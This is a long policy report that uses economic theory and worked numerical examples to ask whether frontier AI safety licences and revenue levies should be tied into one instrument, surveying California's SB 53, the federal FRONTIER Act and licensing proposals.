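# Licences and levies for frontier AI developers: should safety rules and public funding share one instrument?

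## Two goals and two instruments

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have two goals for these companies. The first is to stop them from building or releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. The second is to raise money from them to pay for inspectors, for research, or for people who lose out as AI spreads. A licence can impose safety rules, and a levy can raise money. Some proposals try to do both with one instrument, meaning a policy setting that government can change on its own, such as the strictness of a standard or the rate of a charge.

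### Who counts as a frontier developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the group at only five to ten firms in the United States. Statutes describe these firms without naming them, usually by combining a test of the model with a test of the company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses both tests. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including any later rounds, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties,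 such as publishing a safety framework and complying with it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial test. A developer counts as large if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It counts as very large if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending reaches $10 billion. A young company that spends billions before it sells much would therefore be large under the federal bill but not under California's law. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from that month, uses dollars for both tests. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, it would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop,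 at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

The compute test has begun to miss some frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish explained this by saying much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. A company can thus remain a frontier developer because of one very large model while its other models are exempt from the duties that apply to frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, a tenth of the present one.

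Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this difficulty in 2025. They pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. They also listed questions that anyone counting operations has to settle, such as whether to include the computing that generates artificial training data. They propose looking at the company instead, for example at its total yearly spending on AI research or computing. But a firm with cheap enough methods could build a dangerous model and stay under the spending threshold. Developers are also discussing other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, and finds drawbacks in using it as a limit.

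California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The federal bill would let an official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could adopt Anthropic's figure.

If a safety rule and a levy both apply to "frontier developers", a regulator who lowers the threshold for that category to cover a risky model also makes another developer pay the levy. A legislator who raises the threshold to spare smaller firms gives up revenue.

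### What the safety goal covers, and what the money is for

SB 53 makes the safety goal fairly exact. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer reduces this risk by testing models, holding back any that fail, guarding against model theft and reporting incidents, rather than by paying money to the state.

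Taxes can still serve safety indirectly. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund the government's capacity to oversee the industry. Correction belongs with the safety goal, because a tax that ended a dangerous practice would fully succeed even though it raised no money. The other two concern money and cover three uses that political debate often conflates.

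The narrowest use of a levy is to fund the regulator. A cost-recovery levy charges the supervised companies only what it costs to read their safety frameworks, follow up incident reports and take offenders to court. If supervision cost $20 million a year and eight developers split the cost equally, each would owe $2.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of annual AI spending even for a company that barely reaches the federal bill's "large" tier.

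Safety research and testing is a broader use of the money. Faivre and Cen observe that many oversight schemes depend on immature auditing and measurement technologies, and that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI talent. Funding could pay for better tests and people able to run them. Because this spending isn't tied to a bill for services, a legislature has to choose the budget. The results also help companies that paid nothing, which makes it harder to say what any one developer owes.

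Sharing AI's gains with the public involves far larger sums. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. The revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The need for such money depends on how much work AI displaces and how rich its owners become, not on the cost of supervising eight companies.

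Public-benefit funding is money raised from AI companies for purposes beyond supervision, namely research and gain-sharing. The promise that AI companies will "pay for AI safety" could mean paying an inspector's salary or funding a national research programme, and the two would need very different rates.

### Permissions and payments

Everyday life supplies an example of each basic term.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
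|---|---|---|
| Licence | A permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which an authority can refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw | A driving licence |
| Registration | A duty to give an authority one's details for a list, with no need for its approval | Entering a dog on a town's register |
| Licence condition | A duty that the holder must meet to keep the licence | A bar's duty to close at midnight |
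| Tax | A compulsory payment to government that buys the payer no particular service | Income tax |
| Levy | A compulsory payment by a defined group of firms, usually for a stated purpose | A charge on hotels that pays for the local tourist office |
| Fee | A payment for a particular service or document, often set near its cost | The charge for a passport |
| Corrective charge | A tax that aims to change behaviour by making firms or people pay for the harm or risk they impose on others | A charge on plastic bags |
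| Earmarking | Reserving the revenue of a levy or tax by law for a named use | A fuel tax that the law reserves for roads |

The FRONTIER Act includes both registration and licensing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers register with a new under secretary of commerce but do not need that official's approval before they train or release a model. The organisations that assess the very large developers do need a licence. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer contested it. Under a licence, the burden is usually on the applicant, who has to satisfy the authority before starting.

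The summary contains no levy. Very large developers would have to hire an assessor, but the government would receive none of that money. The bill's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the reporting rules, would bring in revenue only when companies broke the law, so no agency could plan its budget around them.

Legislators use "tax", "levy" and "fee" loosely, so the names of payments are less reliable than the names of permissions. It is safer to classify a payment by who pays it, what sets the amount and where the money goes. Earmarking revenue for a purpose also does not always increase the funding for it. If a law reserves $100 million of levy revenue for safety testing, but the legislature then cuts the testing agency's ordinary budget by $100 million, the agency has no more money than before.

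### How a safety rule and a payment become tied

Tying means linking a safety rule and a payment so that one cannot be changed, met or refused without the other. Two provisions can be in the same statute without being tied. If a legislature can double the tax in one chapter without changing the safety standard in another, it still has two instruments.

The mildest form makes payment a condition of permission. The 2025 budget act of the U.S. Congress has a section on user fees for space launch licensing. Such a fee need not affect the safety standard, although an applicant that passes every check must still pay. The same act has a section on spectrum auctions, in which bids determine who gets permission because the government sells the use of radio frequencies to the highest bidder. A government that sells permissions earns more by selling more of them, which is an awkward incentive if each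 one carries a risk to the public.

A single charge can also do both jobs. Faivre and Cen discuss a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which would push AI companies towards more efficient methods and fund grid upgrades. A tax of $10 per megawatt-hour on 100 million megawatt-hours a year would raise $1 billion if companies didn't change their use, but $600 million if they cut it by 40 percent. The government can set the rate to get the reduction it wants or the revenue it wants, but a single rate would achieve both only by luck. The economist Jan Tinbergen's general rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

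Public ownership ties the two goals together most closely. A shareholder receives part of the profits and has a vote on how the company behaves, so a government with a large enough stake in an AI developer could draw income from it and restrain it through the same shares. The leading proposal of this kind is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half the equity of large AI firms.

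### Where legislation stands in December 2026

American legislators are considering several safety bills and several revenue proposals, mostly drafted separately, and Congress has enacted none of them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting among the leading safety ideas. It reports no clear consensus on which could reach a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on data-centre energy and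 Representative Greg Casar's token tax. Even legislators who pursue both goals have used separate proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two by Senator Mark Warner, one for testing AI models and another for a fund to retrain workers. Casar has also put his token tax and a ban on superintelligence into different bills.

Senate procedure gives them a reason to do so. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, by Lau and colleagues' count. That is enough to pass a levy but four short of the 60 votes that a contested licensing law would need. President Trump could veto either. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants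 to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that in September he suggested existing powers over AI companies were adequate. Some states have set their own rules. Besides California's law, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's requirement of annual independent audits from 2028.

Whichever of these measures pass, legislators will have to decide whether to tie the safety rule to the payment or keep the two separate. Tinbergen's rule favours keeping them separate, and this report tests it on seven cases, ordered roughly from the least tied to the most. The first is federal vetting of frontier models in the United States, a safety control with no levy. Taxes on tokens and AI revenue would raise money without granting or refusing permission. New York's RAISE Act charges developers for their own oversight.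 Great Britain moved its gambling companies from a payment under their licence conditions to a statutory levy. US chip exports to China involve permission in return for payment, and auctioned compute permits would serve both goals with one instrument. The last case is the Sanders bill, with its public shareholding.

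## The one-instrument-per-objective rule and its limits

Jan Tinbergen's rule came out of his practical work at the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, where he became the first director in 1945. Governments then wanted full employment, stable prices and balanced foreign payments all at once, and they could change taxes, public spending, credit and wages to get them. In his 1952 book *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, Tinbergen wrote such problems as systems of equations.

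An economist making a forecast takes the policy settings as known and works out the results. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, reversed this by taking the results the government wants as known and solving for the policy settings. As in school algebra, two equations can generally be solved if there are two unknowns, but not if there is only one.

### Two targets as two equations

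Suppose a government has a safety standard, whose strictness is x, and a levy on frontier developers, whose rate is t percent of their sales. Safety S is a score on an index, and net revenue R is in units of $100 million a year. The numbers are invented:

S = 2x + 0.5t

R = 3t − 0.5x

Each point of strictness adds 2 to safety. It also costs the Treasury $50 million, because slower releases reduce the companies' profits and therefore the other taxes they pay. Each percentage point on the levy raises $300 million and adds 0.5 to safety, because companies facing a higher charge deploy their models a little less widely. The government wants safety of S = 20 and revenue of R = 10, or $1 billion a year.

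If revenue R is 10, then 3t − 0.5x = 10, so x = 6t − 20. Substituting this into the safety equation gives 12.5t − 40 = 20, so t = 4.8 and x = 8.8. No other pair of settings meets both targets. The table compares this solution with what the government gets from fewer instruments.

| Policy | x | t | Safety (target 20) | Revenue (target 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and levy, set separately | 8.8 | 4.8 | 20 | 10 |
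| Levy alone, set to raise the money | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Levy alone, set to reach the safety target | 0 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Standard alone, set to reach the safety target | 10 | 0 | 20 | −5 |
| Package with t = x, set to raise the money | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Package with t = x, set to reach the safety target | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

The levy has some effect on safety, but a government that relied on it alone would have to take 40 percent of sales and collect $12 billion to reach its safety target. The package contains both a standard and a levy, but it fails because a formula forces the two to move together. Safety and revenue therefore always both equal 2.5x, while the government wants one to be twice the other.

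A graph with x on one axis and t on the other shows why. The settings that give S = 20 form one straight line, those that give R = 10 form another, and the two lines cross at a single point. A government with both instruments can choose any point on the graph, including the crossing. With the levy alone it can move only along one axis, and with the package only along a diagonal, and neither path passes through the crossing.

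The rule requires the instruments to be independent. Suppose the government added a second levy with half the effect of the first on both safety and revenue. The two levies would count as only one instrument, because both would move safety and revenue in the same proportion of one to six. In general, if safety is S = ax + bt and revenue is R = cx + dt, the settings x and t can reach any pair of targets as long as ad − bc is not zero. It is 6.25 here, but would be zero with the two levies.

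The targets also have to be independent. A government that happened to want S = 20 and R = 20 could hit both with the package. If it wanted S = 20 and R = 10 instead, it could hit both exactly by changing the package's formula so that t is six-elevenths of x. But that formula would work only while the government wanted twice as much safety as revenue and the four coefficients stayed the same. A legislature that raised its revenue target to 15 would have to rewrite the formula, which would mean using a second instrument.

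### One law can contain two instruments

Tinbergen's rule requires only that officials can change the standard and the levy separately. It is therefore an objection to tying the two rigidly, as in the package with t = x. People sometimes take it to mean that safety and money belong in different laws or agencies, but a single statute can let officials change each one separately, and the two can also share a regulator and an annual form for developers.

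The rule also offers little guidance on a licence that lapses when the holder fails to pay, because the legislature can still set the fee and the standard separately and so reach both targets on paper. The difficulty comes at enforcement, when an authority has to decide whether to close down a safe company that owes money or let the debt go.

The two instruments have to be set together, because in the example the standard also affects revenue and the levy also affects safety. It is therefore a second misreading to think that each goal has its own instrument and the people in charge of one can ignore the other. Suppose the regulator starts from the solution and raises the safety target from 20 to 25, leaving the levy at 4.8. It has to tighten the standard to 11.3, and revenue falls to 8.75, which is $125 million short. To hit both targets, the government would have to set the standard at 11.2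 and raise the levy to 5.2, even though the revenue target hasn't changed.

In *Problems of planning economic policy*, an article first published in 1959, Tinbergen (1998) complained that governments often change one instrument at a time, believing it will achieve one particular aim. For example, a minister raises a tax to balance the budget and disregards employment, and later a colleague changes spending to help employment and disregards the budget. He thought this happened partly because each minister answers separately to parliament. He proposed reviewing all the instruments together at fixed times, ideally on budget day and perhaps again every quarter or half-year.

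For frontier AI, this would mean that the officials who set a levy rate should know what standard the safety regulator plans, and the regulator should know what rate they plan. The separate American bills would give Congress the two instruments that Tinbergen's rule requires, but nobody has the job of setting them together.

An instrument also has to be adjustable. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could change the thresholds to make the rules lighter but never stricter. If a statute caps a levy's rate, the levy stops being an instrument once it reaches the cap, because the government cannot raise it further. In the example, if the government insisted on its safety target, a cap of 4 percent would leave it with a standard of 9 and revenue of 7.5 instead of 10.

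### Fixed targets and trade-offs

The derivation assumes that a government has exact targets and counts any miss as failure. Tinbergen regarded this as a simplification. He wrote in the 1959 article that the true problem is to maximise social welfare over time. Economists know too little to solve it, so they assume that meeting some set of targets, such as full employment and a stable price level, amounts to the best attainable result.

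Henri Theil, who later succeeded Tinbergen in Rotterdam, developed the alternative in the 1950s. Theil's policymaker has preferred values but accepts misses, and tries to keep the total loss from them low. The usual measure of loss squares each miss and adds the squares, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

With equal weight on both goals, the best the rigid package can do on this measure is x = t = 6, which gives S = 15 and R = 15. Safety is 5 too low and revenue 5 too high, so the squared misses add up to 25 + 25 = 50. A government that put four times as much weight on safety as on revenue would choose x = t = 7.2 and get 18 of each. With the levy alone and equal weights, the best rate is about 4.3 percent, which leaves safety at 2.2 and raises the total to 327. Setting x and t separately meets both targets and brings the total to zero.

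Under Theil's version of the rule, officials can weigh what tying loses, which they can in principle estimate, against what it saves, such as a second collection office or a second round of negotiation with the companies. If the loss is small, a tied package may be the better choice. The strict version of the rule can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish a miss of 0.1 from a miss of 18.

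A government often wants a minimum level of each objective rather than an exact amount. If S must be at least 20 and R at least 10, the package with x = t = 8 satisfies both requirements, and so does a 40 percent levy with no standard. One instrument is then enough if the government does not mind overshooting. The package collects $1 billion more than the required minimum, and the levy alone collects $11 billion more.

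Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the money. If a levy is meant to recover costs, collecting more than those costs breaks the terms on which the companies pay. If it is meant to share gains, a legislature might welcome the extra revenue. Tying is therefore easier to defend when there is no set limit on how much to raise. But collecting more than the legislature needs still does harm, because the levy discourages some safe and useful uses of AI.

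### Uncertain effects

The example also assumes that the government knows the coefficients. Nobody knows how much a given test requirement reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and a regulator who believes the coefficient is 2 may find that it is 1 or 3.

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that uncertainty about a policy's effect changes the best policy, because using more of the policy widens the range of possible results. When only outside events are uncertain, such as a recession, a policymaker who measures the harm of missing a target by the square of the miss can plan for the expected value of those events.

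In a simplified example without the levy, each point of strictness adds 2 to safety on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the safety target is 20. If the regulator were certain of the 2, it would set strictness, x, at 10. Under uncertainty, the expected squared miss is (20 − 2x)² for the average shortfall plus x² for the spread. At x = 10 the total is 0 + 100 = 100. At x = 8 it is 16 + 64 = 80, the lowest possible. The regulator therefore does best by aiming for 16, even though safety will then fall 4 short of the target on average.

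More instruments help here, even with a single target. Suppose the regulator can also require outside audits, with the same average effect and spread as the standard but unrelated errors. The best policy then uses 4.44 of each, and the expected squared miss falls from 80 to about 44, for the same reason that an investor reduces risk by buying several shares instead of one. Tinbergen's count is therefore a minimum, and a government that is unsure of its instruments has reason to use more instruments than it has goals.

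Uncertainty is another reason not to tie the standard and the levy rigidly, because revenue is easier to predict than safety. Suppose officials using the package at x = t = 8 discover that the standard is only half as effective as they thought, so that each point adds 1 to S instead of 2. To restore S = 20, they must raise x to 13.3. The formula then raises the levy to 13.3 percent too, which increases revenue from 20 to 33.3, although no one has decided that the public needs more money. If officials could set the two separately, they would raise the standard from 8.8 to 16.9 and the levy from 4.8 to 6.2, and revenue would stay at 10. Safety regulators are likely to make many such discoveries, and under a tied system each one leads to a dispute about tax as well as safety.

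Brainard's advice to hold back is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because it relies on minimising squared misses, which treats too much safety as being just as bad as too little. Suppose the effect per point is either 1 or 3, with equal chances, which keeps the same average and spread as before. Brainard's setting of x = 8 then gives a safety score of either 8 or 24. A regulator who had to be sure of reaching 20 would choose x = 20, which is two and a half times Brainard's setting and twice the setting that would be right if the effect were known. Such strictness has its own drawbacks, but where a shortfall means mass casualties, uncertainty about a policy's effect can be a reason to make the policy stricter, rather than milder as in monetary policy.

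*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result to decisions over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best. A levy suits this approach well because a legislature can start at 2 percent, see how much it raises and then move to 3. A safety regulator can also adjust gradually for harms that give early warnings, such as minor security incidents, but it learns little about rare disasters from years without one.

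*Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a 1999 Bank of England paper, raises a further difficulty with Brainard's whole approach. The approach assumes that the structure of the model is known and that the uncertainty has known probabilities, which analysts can reduce with a large data set from a stable period. Policymakers arguably face a wider uncertainty about whether they have the right model at all. Frontier AI offers neither a stable period nor a large data set. A standard that worked on one generation of AI models may do nothing for the next, in which case the coefficient of 2 would be out of date as well as imprecise.

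Uncertainty also affects whether it is better to fix a price and let the quantity vary or to fix the quantity and let the price vary. Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in 1974, and it becomes important when regulators auction compute permits.

### Who should control which instrument

Tinbergen's rule shows whether instrument settings exist that would hit every target, but not whether officials will find them. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, examined what happens when different authorities each adjust one instrument to pursue one goal.

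Robert Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment at home and balanced payments abroad. It has two instruments, the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Each instrument affects both goals. Raising the interest rate or the surplus reduces spending, and so reduces imports. But a higher interest rate has an extra effect on foreign payments because it also attracts capital from other countries.

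Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit. If the finance ministry tries to close the deficit by raising taxes, spending falls and unemployment may rise. The central bank responds by cutting the interest rate. Spending recovers, but capital leaves the country, and the payments deficit becomes larger than at the start. The ministry raises taxes again, and both instruments move further from the right settings. If the roles are exchanged, the central bank raises the interest rate to close the deficit, the ministry cuts taxes to protect employment, and each round leaves a smaller deficit. Mundell concluded that authorities should pair each policy with the objective it influences most, and presented this as a necessary companion to Tinbergen's rule.

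"Most influence" is a comparison of ratios. Even if the interest rate were the more powerful instrument for both goals, it would still be assigned to foreign payments as long as its advantage was greater there.

The same thing happens in the AI example if a safety agency controls the standard, x, and a revenue agency controls the levy, t. Both instruments start at zero, and each agency in turn adjusts its instrument to meet its own goal. The safety agency sets x at 10, and the revenue agency sets t at 5. Because the levy also improves safety a little, the safety agency then relaxes the standard to 8.75, and the revenue agency lowers the levy to 4.79. After one more round, the two agencies reach the solution, 8.80 and 4.80, without coordinating.

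Now suppose the safety agency sets the levy and the revenue agency sets the standard, starting almost at the solution, with x = 9 and t = 4.8. Safety is 20.4, slightly above target, so the safety agency lowers the levy to 4 percent. Revenue drops to 7.5, and the revenue agency can recover it only by weakening the standard to x = 4. Safety has now fallen to 10, so the safety agency raises the levy to 24 percent. That pushes revenue far above the revenue agency's target of exactly 10, and the agency tightens the standard to x = 124 to bring it back down. Each round makes the error 24 times larger.

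No government would go that far, but the first steps are realistic. A finance ministry that decided how many AI licences to sell, or how strict their requirements should be, would control the safety instrument while also being responsible for the budget. When receipts fell, it could make up the shortfall by approving more models. Mundell's principle is a reason to leave these decisions to a safety authority, even where one statute covers both goals.

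The principle matters less if one body sets both instruments together, because it can solve the two equations directly. Mundell noted that authorities who do not want to assign instruments to goals can still use the analysis to tell which settings are too high and which are too low. But a single AI regulator would need to care about both goals equally, and it might not if its budget depended on the levy.

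### Several failures at once

The example counts safety as one target, but a lack of safety can have more than one cause. Frontier AI plausibly has several market failures, which are situations where private decisions lead to a wasteful result. Developers do not bear all the losses from a catastrophe that harms others. They invest too little in safety research because competitors can use the results for free. And neither customers nor officials can easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A strict safety standard addresses the first problem, but it does little to increase research and works badly as long as safe models are hard to identify.

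On this view, the safety goal alone may call for a standard, research funding and a duty to disclose. The number of targets is partly a matter of judgement, and so is the number of instruments needed under Tinbergen's rule. An economist who sees three market failures will want three instruments for what a lawyer might regard as one problem, "unsafe AI", that needs only one.

Governments can seldom correct every failure, however. Economists call a situation "second-best" when some obstacle rules out the ideal policy, so that the usual advice about the remaining choices may no longer hold. In *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, Bennear and Stavins (2007) argue that using several instruments on one environmental problem can be optimal in such situations. This can happen when there are multiple market failures and policymakers can correct only some of them at any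 one time, or when an outside constraint, often a political one, blocks part of the solution.

The political case fits the United States. Suppose industry opposition keeps the standard from rising above x = 6, when the original solution needs 8.8. The government could make up the difference in safety by raising the levy to 16 percent, but that would bring in $4.5 billion, far more than it wants. Or it could add a third instrument, such as outside audits, each unit of which adds 1 to safety and nothing to revenue. With the standard stuck at 6, a levy of 4.33 percent and 5.83 units of audits would meet both targets. The third instrument is needed because the government can adjust only the levy and the audits, and it has two targets to meet.

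The Senate filibuster is a constraint of this kind, since it can stop a licensing law but not a levy. A senator who would prefer a licence might reasonably support a corrective charge that achieves some of what the licence would. The charge would be a poor safety instrument by the standards of the example, but the licence may not be available.

Governments could use this reasoning to excuse almost any combination of instruments, and Bennear and Stavins warn against using it that way. Several instruments can be justified in these two kinds of case, but it does not follow that the combinations governments actually adopt are justified. Anyone who defends a combined levy and licence on second-best grounds has to name the obstacle, show that the extra instrument works around it, and show that the obstacle will last, because one that disappears after the next election is a weak reason for linking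 the two permanently.

### Redistribution through rules or through taxes

Sharing AI's gains with the public is a form of redistribution. Two Harvard Law School professors made the best-known argument for redistributing through the tax system rather than through other legal rules.

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) begins with an objection to its own position. Income taxes discourage work, so governments redistribute less than they would like, and legal rules could perhaps make up some of the difference. For example, a court might order rich defendants to pay more in damages than the harm they caused.

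They answer that the rich will respond to such a rule just as they respond to a tax. Suppose high earners pay 30 percent income tax and lose a further 1 percent of income through a legal rule that favours the poor, so they keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the government drops the rule and raises the tax to 31 percent, they still keep 69 cents and work just as much, and the poor can receive the same amount. The rule also led rich people to take too many precautions and poor people too few, and the tax avoids that waste. Economists often call this the double-distortion argument, since the rule distorts both work and the conduct it regulates, while the tax distorts only work.

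In a fuller calculation by Kaplow and Shavell, everyone bears expected costs of $1,000 under an efficient accident rule. A redistributive rule lowers this to $500 for people with no income and raises it to $2,000 for those earning $100,000. If incomes are spread evenly between these extremes, the average cost is $1,250, so the redistributive rule wastes $250 per person. Restoring the efficient rule and raising the income tax rate from 20 to 21.5 percent, with larger payments to the poorest, leaves everyone as well off as before and gives the government an extra $250 per person to distribute.

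On this argument, an AI regulator should set safety standards only for safety and leave redistribution to taxes. It should not make a standard stricter than safety requires because a developer is rich, or weaker because a developer is struggling. Nor should it demand useless tests to direct contracts to deserving firms. Tinbergen's rule allows this conclusion but does not require it, because a government with two instruments can hit its targets whichever ones it has. Kaplow and Shavell add a reason to prefer taxes for redistribution.

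In an appendix, however, they rank three ways of taking money from yacht owners: the income tax is best, a special tax on yachting is second, and a distorted legal rule is worst. The yachting tax does not affect safety precautions, but unlike the income tax, it pushes people from yachting towards golf. By the same logic, a levy on AI companies would be a better tool for gain-sharing than a distorted safety standard, but a worse one than general taxation.

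A footnote gives an exception that may matter a great deal for AI. The special tax may be better if there is already too much yachting, as there might be under a negligence rule. Under that rule, someone who takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to do less of the activity. Similarly, a developer that meets a safety standard does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may build and deploy more than it would if it did. A levy can then correct part of the excess while raising money, which is why the safety equation includes 0.5t.

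#### The reply and the answer to it

In *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (1997), Chris Sanchirico accepted that courts should not make damages depend on a person's income, but denied that legal rules should therefore ignore distribution. He changed one assumption in the Kaplow and Shavell model, that everyone is equally good at avoiding accidents. If people differ, then how often they cause accidents is evidence of how well off they are, which the income tax does not fully capture. Courts should set damages somewhat below the harm caused when better-off people are more careful, and somewhat above it when they are more careless. Either way, the rule applies to everyone alike but helps those who are worse off.

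The proof relies on the fact that a small change from the most efficient rule reduces efficiency by almost nothing. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from that rule, a shift of 1 produces a loss of 1, but a shift of 0.1 produces a loss of only 0.01. Any gain in fairness that is proportional to the shift will therefore outweigh the loss if the shift is small enough. Sanchirico concluded that determining the proper mix of rules and taxes requires evidence beyond the model.

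In *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) conceded that such adjustments can be right in principle but denied that they amount to favouring the poor. They imagined a population of equally rich yacht owners, some of them clumsy. The clumsy owners cause more collisions and also damage their own rugs and cars. Sanchirico's reasoning would lower damages to help them, although none of them is poor. Penalising yachting might also be worthwhile because it takes time away from work, but the same logic could favour private jets, which save time. Kaplow and Shavell added that even where an adjustment is worthwhile, taxing the activity is usually a better way to make it than changing the legal rule.

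Sanchirico shows that the case for pure efficiency does not always hold, but Kaplow and Shavell show that the exceptions give little support to the usual proposal to make rules harsher for the rich. Critics of Kaplow and Shavell have also questioned whether legislatures ever pass the redistributive taxes, since a surplus that could be shared with the poor does not help them unless it is shared. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge the argument that political power keeps taxes below the ideal level, but reply that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing. Because that reply concerns courts, it has less force against a legislature that has one chance to pass an AI law and doubts that it will get a second chance to pass a tax.

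Sanchirico's argument that small departures from the best rule do little harm is weakest for catastrophic risk. He notes that the result requires smooth functions, with no sharp edge at the best point. A safety rule can have such an edge. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon once a certain safeguard is missing, slightly weakening the rule that requires the safeguard could do great harm. The argument probably holds for routine duties such as reporting deadlines, where a legislature could give small firms an extra week at little risk.

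Both sides reject rules that vary with a party's income only to redistribute, which bears on the revenue thresholds in California's law and the federal bill. The cost of the heavier duties for large developers works like a tax on growing past the threshold. Lawmakers can justify the threshold on safety grounds if larger companies tend to have more dangerous models or can run the same tests at lower cost. If the only purpose is to make rich companies carry more of the burden, a levy with a higher rate for larger firms would do that without exempting a small firm's dangerous model.

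## A licence without a levy: federal vetting of frontier models in the United States

During 2026 the United States government began to influence when some frontier models could reach the public, without charging their developers. Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Trump's executive order on the subject ruled out mandatory licensing. Whether this still amounted to licensing depends on what a licence involves, so it helps to start with deliberately designed licensing systems.

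### How a safety licence works

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how licensing could apply to frontier models, citing air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents.

A legislature first has to choose what triggers the licence. Under a deployment licence, which resembles the approval of a new medicine, a developer needs permission only to release a model widely. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for the most dangerous models, because thieves can take a model before its release and developers use new models internally. When Meta gave selected researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted its weights (the numbers that make up the model) on public websites within a week. A development licence therefore applies before training begins. Such early controls are less common, but American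 law has them for experimental aircraft and laboratories that hold dangerous germs.

For a development licence, the applicant might then have to show that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks of the planned training run. For a deployment licence, it would test what dangerous things the model can do and how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would check the results.

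Anderljung and colleagues sketch four decisions the authority could make. A developer can release a model without extra restrictions if severe risks are extremely unlikely. If the tests leave real doubt, it can release the model but has to keep the weights from risky recipients and monitor for problems, perhaps for 12 months. If only some uses are dangerous, it has to block those uses and may have to check its customers' identities. If nobody can reliably contain the risks, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

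These restrictions become licence conditions. If someone finds a new way round the model's safeguards, the developer has to repeat the assessment, and the authority can tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control. They did not want to license the models of 2023, because they thought doing so would burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted governments to invest first in standards, reliable tests and expert staff.

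### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a more detailed design in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It wants an independent commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to issue three kinds of licence.

A training licence would cover any training run above 10^25 operations, the threshold that Anthropic now also favours for frontier rules. The applicant would submit a plan for managing the model's risks, including procedures for shutting it down.

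A compute licence would require data centres and cloud companies that operate above 10^17 operations per second to track their hardware and check who rents it. At exactly that speed, a data centre would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold. The licence would therefore cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone in any useful time. But twelve of them together could reach the threshold in about three months, and their customer records might help the regulator spot an undeclared training run.

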